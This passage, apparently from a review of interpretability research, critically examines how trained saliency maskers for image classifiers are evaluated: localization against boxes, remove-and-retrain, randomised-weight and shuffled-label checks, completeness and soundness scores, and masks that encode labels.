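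Whether infilling hurts also depends on the score used. In classifier-agnostic training, the DFNet infiller made localization clearly worse but left pixel average precision almost unchanged (61.24 without it and 60.94 with it). The maps ranked pixels about as well with infilling as without it, so much of the drop in localization probably came from turning the maps into boxes, since a smaller or more broken-up mask can easily produce a box that is too small.

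A deeper problem with both human-drawn boxes and outlines is that they record where the object is, whereas a saliency map should show what the classifier used. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow, a correct map highlights the snow and therefore scores badly.

Choe and colleagues give a formal version of this point, with ducks as the example. Even a method that measures exactly how strongly each kind of patch indicates the class can separate object from background only if every part of the object indicates the class at least as strongly as every part of the background. Water is a better sign of a duck than a duck's feet are, because many duck photographs show water and few show feet. Any threshold that includes the feet therefore includes the water. Choe and colleagues give this as a reason why labels alone are not enough to train a method to locate objects. For interpretability,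 it means that good localization is weak evidence of a good explanation.

### Tuning on human-drawn boxes

Choe and colleagues argue that most methods meant to find objects without training on boxes still use them, because researchers choose thresholds and other settings by checking which ones locate objects best. This is a hidden form of supervision, and methods that receive more of it look better.

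To compare the methods fairly, Choe and colleagues tried 30 random settings of each and gave them all the same tuning data, which on ImageNet was ten images per class with bounding boxes. Five methods published after CAM had reported clear improvements over it. In this comparison, their average scores across three datasets and three classifiers ranged from 1.1 points below CAM's to 0.2 above. Choe and colleagues also trained a simple network directly on the ten ImageNet images per class. With ResNet-50, it was right on 67.5 per cent of ImageNet images, against 64.2 per cent for CAM.

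Phang and colleagues tuned on 50 images per class with human-drawn boxes, five times that allowance. This tuning can fit the masks to the size of the boxes, because the weight of the size penalty directly controls how much of the image a mask covers, but it cannot teach a masker what objects look like. Some of the low localization error may therefore reflect this fit to box size rather than masks that better identify the evidence the classifier uses.

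The masker trained on ten images per class used no boxes in training, but its training recipe came from tests on 50,000 images with boxes. Its localization error was 38.5, compared with 32.5 for the simple network that Choe and colleagues trained on ten boxed images per class, measured at that network's best threshold. If the aim is to find objects and some boxes are available, training on them directly works better.

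### Removing the salient pixels and retraining

Phang and colleagues also ran three "sanity checks" from earlier work, which test whether a map depends on the classifier and the data. One is remove-and-retrain, which comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019). The experimenter deletes the most salient pixels from the training images, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If those pixels were important, accuracy should fall. Without retraining, accuracy might fall just because the classifier had never seen images with blank patches.

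Phang and colleagues trained new ResNet-50 networks in this way, with increasing shares of pixels removed. Accuracy fell steeply for both final maskers, and faster for the classifier-agnostic one. They treat the steep fall as passing the test and mention no comparison with random removal. That comparison matters because Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods were no better than assigning importance at random.

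The classifier-agnostic masker's advantage is also unsurprising, because this check closely resembles its training, in which the masker removes salient pixels and a classifier learns from the rest.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a flaw in the test. The new classifier can learn to recognise the class from the shape of the blank region, such as the cat-shaped hole left when a cat is neatly removed. Jethani and colleagues had found a similar leak of class information in trained maskers in 2021.

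Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after removal, and let I measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Rong and colleagues split what the new classifier can learn into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The last term can cancel the second only if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. When every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is easy to recover, so the last term cancels almost none of the second.

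The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for full images. They also ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a constant value, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. It rose to 0.61 when they filled each gap using its neighbouring pixels and a little noise.

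This leak makes the maskers' pass somewhat more convincing, because accuracy fell even though the leak keeps it up. But it weakens the comparison between the two maskers, because their masks have different shapes and may leak different amounts. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to the blurriness of maps, both in the original test and in Rong and colleagues' repaired version. That bias could affect the results for these maskers, which enlarge their maps from coarse grids.

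### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

The other two checks come from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, the experimenter replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compares the new maps with the originals. A method whose maps stay the same cannot be explaining what the classifier learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular gradient method with attractive maps, failed this test. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier.

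As Phang and colleagues randomised more layers of the classifier, their saliency maps became less similar to the originals, so the maps passed the test. But this test is probably much easier for a trained masker than for a gradient method. The masker learned from the activations of a trained classifier. Random weights produce activations unlike any in its training data, so its output will almost certainly change. A masker that had only learned to find large objects, whatever the classifier used to make its predictions, would pass for the same reason. This argument is based on the masker's design, not on an experiment. A harder test would train a new masker for the randomised classifier and check whether it still outlined the objects.

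It is also unclear what a pass means for the classifier-agnostic masker, whose maps are supposed to hold for any classifier.

In the shuffled-label test, a second classifier learns the training images with randomly reassigned labels. It can only memorise these labels, so a map that depends on the real link between images and labels should change. When maps for the ordinary and shuffled classifiers were compared, the rank correlations between pixels were between −0.07 and 0.13, and structural similarity, which compares local patterns, was at most 0.02. A measure based on edge direction gave 0.49 for the fixed-classifier masker and 0.52 for the classifier-agnostic one. Phang and colleagues describe the similarity as low overall, which is fair for all but the edge-based measure.

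Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question how much the weight test can show. Most ImageNet pictures have one centred object, so a random network and a trained one might both produce maps of that object, even if the method does respond to the network. They built tasks in which the right answer was known and differed from what a random network would highlight. In one, they put two small pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from a chosen group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the test on ordinary images, passed on these, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one.

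Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, even when researchers do it carefully. Their paired pictures would be a better test of a masker than random weights, because they can show whether the map is right as well as whether it changes.

### An independent retest

In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) tested the best classifier-agnostic masker released by Phang and colleagues. They used 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and introduced two scores based on the logical concepts of completeness and soundness. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it cannot prove false ones. Likewise, a saliency method should be able to justify a label to which the classifier assigns a high probability, but not one to which it assigns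 a low probability.

Let f be the probability that the classifier gives to some label on the full image. To score a map for that label, Gupta and colleagues start from a grey image, restore the pixels in the order of the map, and average the label's probability over the whole process. Call this average g. Then

completeness = min(g / f, 1) and soundness = min(f / g, 1).

The best value for both is 1. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the worst value over all labels, with limits that stop very small probabilities from dominating. They then average these values over images.

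In one of their examples, the classifier labels a photograph "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with 0.13. The map from Phang and colleagues' masker gave an average of 0.43 for "desk", so its completeness for that label was 0.43 / 0.67 = 0.64. A mask that Gupta and colleagues fitted to "desktop computer" with a weak smoothness penalty raised that label's average to 0.29. Its soundness was only 0.13 / 0.29, or about 0.44, because it made the classifier more confident in the label than the full photograph did.

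| Method | Completeness | Soundness | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-agnostic masker | 0.71 | 0.84 | −0.27 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.85 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Gupta and colleagues, random-image fill | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.90 |
| Gupta and colleagues, grey fill | 0.64 | 0.76 | −0.35 |
| Centred blob | 0.64 | 0.71 | −0.97 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 | −0.35 |

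The masker had the highest completeness of the five earlier methods Gupta and colleagues tested. This is good evidence for the masker, because the result didn't depend on Phang and colleagues' tuning or their choice of metric. It didn't depend on objects being centred either. When Gupta and colleagues cropped the images to a random corner, the centred blob's completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.50, but the masker's fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. On the saliency metric, however, the masker again did worse than a centred blob, and this time it also did worse than a random map.

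Its soundness of 0.84 means much less, because the masker returns the same mask for every label. It isn't built to find a mask that justifies a wrong label, so it rarely produces one. Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating", though possibly unintentional. When they made their own method reuse one mask for all labels, its soundness rose sharply with no loss of completeness.

Their method fits a separate mask to each image and label, using a frozen classifier. It differs from earlier methods mainly in filling the hidden area with pixels from another training photograph during fitting. The classifier must then predict the label from the visible part despite competing evidence in the fill. Masks fitted this way scored 0.84 on completeness, against 0.64 for masks fitted with grey. Both were scored with a grey fill, which should have favoured the masks fitted with grey, so the gain doesn't come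 just from using the same fill for fitting and scoring.

Phang and colleagues did not test infilling with pixels from other photographs. Gupta and colleagues trained no masker and measured something other than localization, so their result doesn't apply directly to Phang and colleagues' maskers. But it shows that the choice of fill can matter a great deal when the score depends on the classifier instead of human-drawn boxes.

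## Where the study sits in interpretability research

Phang and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "salient". Fixed-classifier training should produce a map of the pixels one particular network uses, while classifier-agnostic training should produce a map of every pixel that some network could use. They concede that the second kind of map "may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier".

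Finding all the evidence can still be useful. Żołna and colleagues give the example of medical imaging, where it is critical to show everything in the image that could affect the diagnosis. Suppose a mammogram shows two suspicious areas and a classifier needs only one of them for its prediction. An accurate saliency map of that classifier may leave out the other, which the radiologist also has to check. Phang and colleagues also mention medical diagnosis, but as a field where people want explanations before they trust a model.

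Someone who has to approve the classifier needs a classifier-dependent map. Suppose one hospital's scanner leaves a mark in the corner of every image, and that hospital treats the most serious cases. Some classifier could use the mark as a shortcut, so a complete classifier-agnostic map would include it. That map would show that the shortcut exists, but not whether the classifier under review uses it.

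Localization error doesn't suit classifier-agnostic maps either, because background such as the snow around the polar bear is also usable evidence. The classifier-agnostic masker's low error suggests that it leaves out much of the useful background, perhaps because the penalty on mask size outweighs the benefit of covering weak evidence.

### Masks that carry the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a problem with methods that train a masker and a classifier together to predict the label from as few visible features as possible. The masker receives the whole input, while the classifier receives only what the mask leaves visible. The masker can therefore predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of features.

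Their clearest example is L2X, a 2018 method, applied to handwritten digits. When L2X's classifier received only one pixel per image, it still classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly. A single pixel reveals very little about a digit, but the masker can choose one position for every 3 and another for every 7, and the classifier can learn which position stands for which digit.

Jethani and colleagues prove that such a code is the best solution to the shared objective when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. The masker then never needs to show more than one feature. ImageNet would easily meet the second condition, since a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixel positions and there are only 1,000 classes.

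A code can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. A heart scan is the better guide to the risk of death if the troponin level is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better if it is normal. A masker could show the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and the classifier could infer the troponin result from which one it received. Troponin would never appear in the explanation, even though it mattered for every patient.

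Jethani and colleagues detect codes with a check called EVAL-X, which trains a separate classifier on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. Random masks contain no information about the class, so this classifier never learns a code. It got 11.4 per cent of the digits right when given the single pixels L2X selected, which is close to guessing. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its classifier on random masks, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 86.7 per cent under EVAL-X.

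### How far the objection reaches

In their main experiments, Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, a similar method called INVASE, REAL-X, and a version of REAL-X with joint training. They did not test the method of Phang and colleagues. Their objection that a classifier can learn a code from the masks does not apply to the fixed-classifier masker, because its classifier is frozen. However, they also criticise maskers of that kind because the classifier never trained on images with blank regions, so its output on them may be unreliable.

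How far the objection applies to the classifier-agnostic masker depends on which part of the training objective is used. The masked-out part trains the masker and the classifier against each other. If the shape of the hole revealed the class, the classifier would learn to use it and the masker's score would drop, so this part discourages masks that encode the class in their shape. Żołna and colleagues used only this part, so the objection hardly affects their method.

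The masked-in part rewards the masker when the classifier succeeds, which is the shared goal that Jethani and colleagues warn about. A classifier trained only on clean and masked-out images, like that of Żołna and colleagues, is not trained to read a code in masked-in images. If it also trained on masked-in images, the two networks could develop such a code together.

Even then, the same mask has to satisfy both parts. A mask that keeps one pixel would leave the object visible in the masked-out image, where the classifier would easily recognise it. The masker could only add a code, for example in the outline, to a mask that already hides the object. But the hole in the masked-out image has the same outline, so the opposing classifier could learn to read the code too.

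The extreme failure seen in L2X probably did not occur here, though the evidence from the component tests is indirect. When Phang and colleagues trained a masker with the masked-in objective alone, nothing in the masked-out image discouraged a code. Yet the localization error was almost the same with changing classifiers as with a frozen one, which can't learn codes. The error would have been much higher if the masks had shrunk to a few coded pixels. A subtler code in the outline might not affect the boxes at all, and a check like EVAL-X would be a better way to look for one.

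The pattern of inputs that a saliency method hides may encode information even without joint training. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) examined standard methods, including Integrated Gradients, on small artificial datasets built from logical rules. On the more complicated datasets, the pattern of hidden inputs consistently carried information of its own.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep joint training but change what replaces the hidden features. Their classifier receives

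zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ,

where xⱼ is the value of feature j, mⱼ is its mask value, and x̂ⱼ is a random draw from the values that feature takes across the dataset. A hidden feature then looks like an ordinary one, which makes it much harder for the classifier to read a code from the mask.

They tested this on artificial data in which the sign of one variable determines which other variables matter. Their theory predicts that a masker using a code can omit this variable half the time without losing accuracy. INVASE identified the variable as important in about 51 per cent of cases, while Hide&Seek's median was 100 per cent. Hide&Seek also trained in 5 seconds, while INVASE took well over an hour.

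The random draws resemble the fill that Gupta and colleagues took from other photographs, except that Ellinson and colleagues draw each feature separately. In a photograph, separately drawn pixels would look like static, and a convolutional network could probably learn to spot them. Ellinson and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, credit records, gene measurements and handwritten digits, so their results don't show whether it would prevent codes on ImageNet.

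### Trained maskers after 2020

Stalder and colleagues trained their masker with nearly the same objective as Phang and colleagues, but cite neither them nor Żołna and colleagues. Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023) used a simpler objective in *Learning to Explain*.

| Component | Phang and colleagues | Stalder and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier during training | Frozen or still learning | Frozen | Frozen |
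| Masked-in classification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Masked-out entropy | Yes | Yes | Optional, not used |
| Size penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smoothness penalty | Yes | Yes | Optional, not used |
| Masker | Two layers on the classifier's activations | Separate full network | Copy of the classifier's main layers, adjusted for each image |

Stalder and colleagues' main addition is a separate mask for each class. During training, they merge the masks of all classes present in the picture and apply the masked-in and masked-out objectives to the merged mask. They also merge the masks of the absent classes and penalise their area to shrink them.

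Stalder and colleagues' network produces a separate mask for each class, whereas Phang and colleagues' masker produces only one mask per image. On photographs containing dogs, the classifier gave "dog" an average probability of 58 per cent. It gave the same average when only the pixels in the dog mask were visible, and 6 per cent when only those in the cat mask were visible. When Stalder and colleagues trained the same network with Dabkowski and Gal's objective, the classifier still gave "dog" 58 per cent with only the cat mask's pixels visible, so those masks were barely specific to a class.

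Barkan and colleagues first train their masker on one image per class, even fewer than the ten that Phang and colleagues tried. They then adjust it for up to 25 steps on each image they want to explain. The adjustment loses some of the speed of a trained masker but lets the method produce a map for any chosen class. The method works on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

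Barkan and colleagues report better scores than earlier methods, but some of the comparison favours their own. In two of their tests, they black out pixels in order of importance and record when the prediction changes. They use the same two tests to choose which version of the masker to keep, including when they adjust it for a single image, so good scores on these tests partly reflect that selection.

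Neither group kept training the classifier, since both wanted to explain an existing one. Stalder and colleagues do suggest retraining the classifier on masked images afterwards, so that it relies less on the background.

The DNA masker that Berman and colleagues published in 2026 also uses a frozen classifier, while Hide&Seek trains both the masker and the classifier. Other methods still use random masks instead of training a masker. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats methods such as LIME as communication over a noisy channel, in which each masked input and the model's response convey limited information. With too few queries, such a method cannot reliably identify the right explanation. A trained masker does not need these repeated queries to explain an image, because its training already involved many.

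### Inputs, training data and components

A saliency map attributes a prediction to parts of the input. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare this with two other kinds of attribution. Data attribution estimates how much each training example influenced a prediction, and component attribution estimates how much each internal part of the network contributed. For the classifier that recognises polar bears by snow, a saliency map could highlight the snow, data attribution could find the training photographs that taught the association, and component attribution could find the neurons that respond to snow.

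Zhang and colleagues argue in this position paper that researchers in the three areas use much the same techniques under different names. They place Dabkowski and Gal's masker beside subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over a network's weights to find a small part that can still do a given task. They list no method that learns a mask over training examples, and they suggest that researchers explore such gaps.

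Zhang and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that the three areas have benefited from developing separately. A common framework doesn't remove the hardest problems. Hiding a neuron, like hiding a pixel, requires choosing what to put in its place. Zhang and colleagues list evaluation as an unsolved problem in all three areas, since an attribution can do well on one metric and badly on another.

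But the kinds of attribution can complement each other. Zhang and colleagues note that an input attribution map may show no reliance on a sensitive feature even when some neurons encode a biased pattern. A saliency map that shows no such reliance is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

### Whether saliency maps are useful

An example from Stalder and colleagues shows how a saliency map can help. Their mask for a picture of a train included the tracks, as did the masks from the other methods they compared. Most pictures of trains in the training data show tracks, so the classifier had probably learned to treat tracks as evidence of a train. An engineer who saw these maps could test the classifier on pictures of trains without tracks.

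In another of their examples, a picture of a horse, the mask spread to some bars below the animal, while four other methods placed most of the importance on the horse itself. The map alone does not show whether the classifier associated the bars with horses or the mask is wrong.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, argues that saliency methods are not reliable explanations without a defined task. Researchers first judged saliency maps by how convincing they looked. Later tests, including the sanity checks with random weights, cast doubt on many of the methods, and then other researchers questioned the tests. She accepts that the maps may be useful but finds no guarantee that they will help with a particular decision. Even a perfect metric would not guarantee this, because people usually just look at the map and can draw the wrong conclusion from it.

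Jethani and colleagues came closer to testing a defined task. They asked two radiologists to judge, for 50 chest X-rays, which method's selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four, and the next best method had 2.29. This test is more relevant to medicine than a comparison with boxes, although it doesn't show that the maps would make a radiologist's diagnoses more accurate.

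Chaszczewicz's argument applies directly to the work of Phang and colleagues. They described two tasks, explaining one classifier and finding all usable evidence, but they chose the settings for both maskers by performance on a third task, locating objects.

### Phang's other research

dblp's *Jason Phang*, a bibliography page last updated in February 2026, lists the 2020 study only as a preprint, with no journal or conference version. It also lists earlier work with Park and Geras on breast cancer screening. Much of Phang's later research concerns language models, including the open model GPT-NeoX-20B and a 2025 study of emotional well-being among ChatGPT users. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, compared the internal activations of language models trained further on twelve tasks. The earlier layers resembled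 one another and so did the later ones, but the two groups differed. The last few layers added so little that the researchers could remove them without hurting performance.
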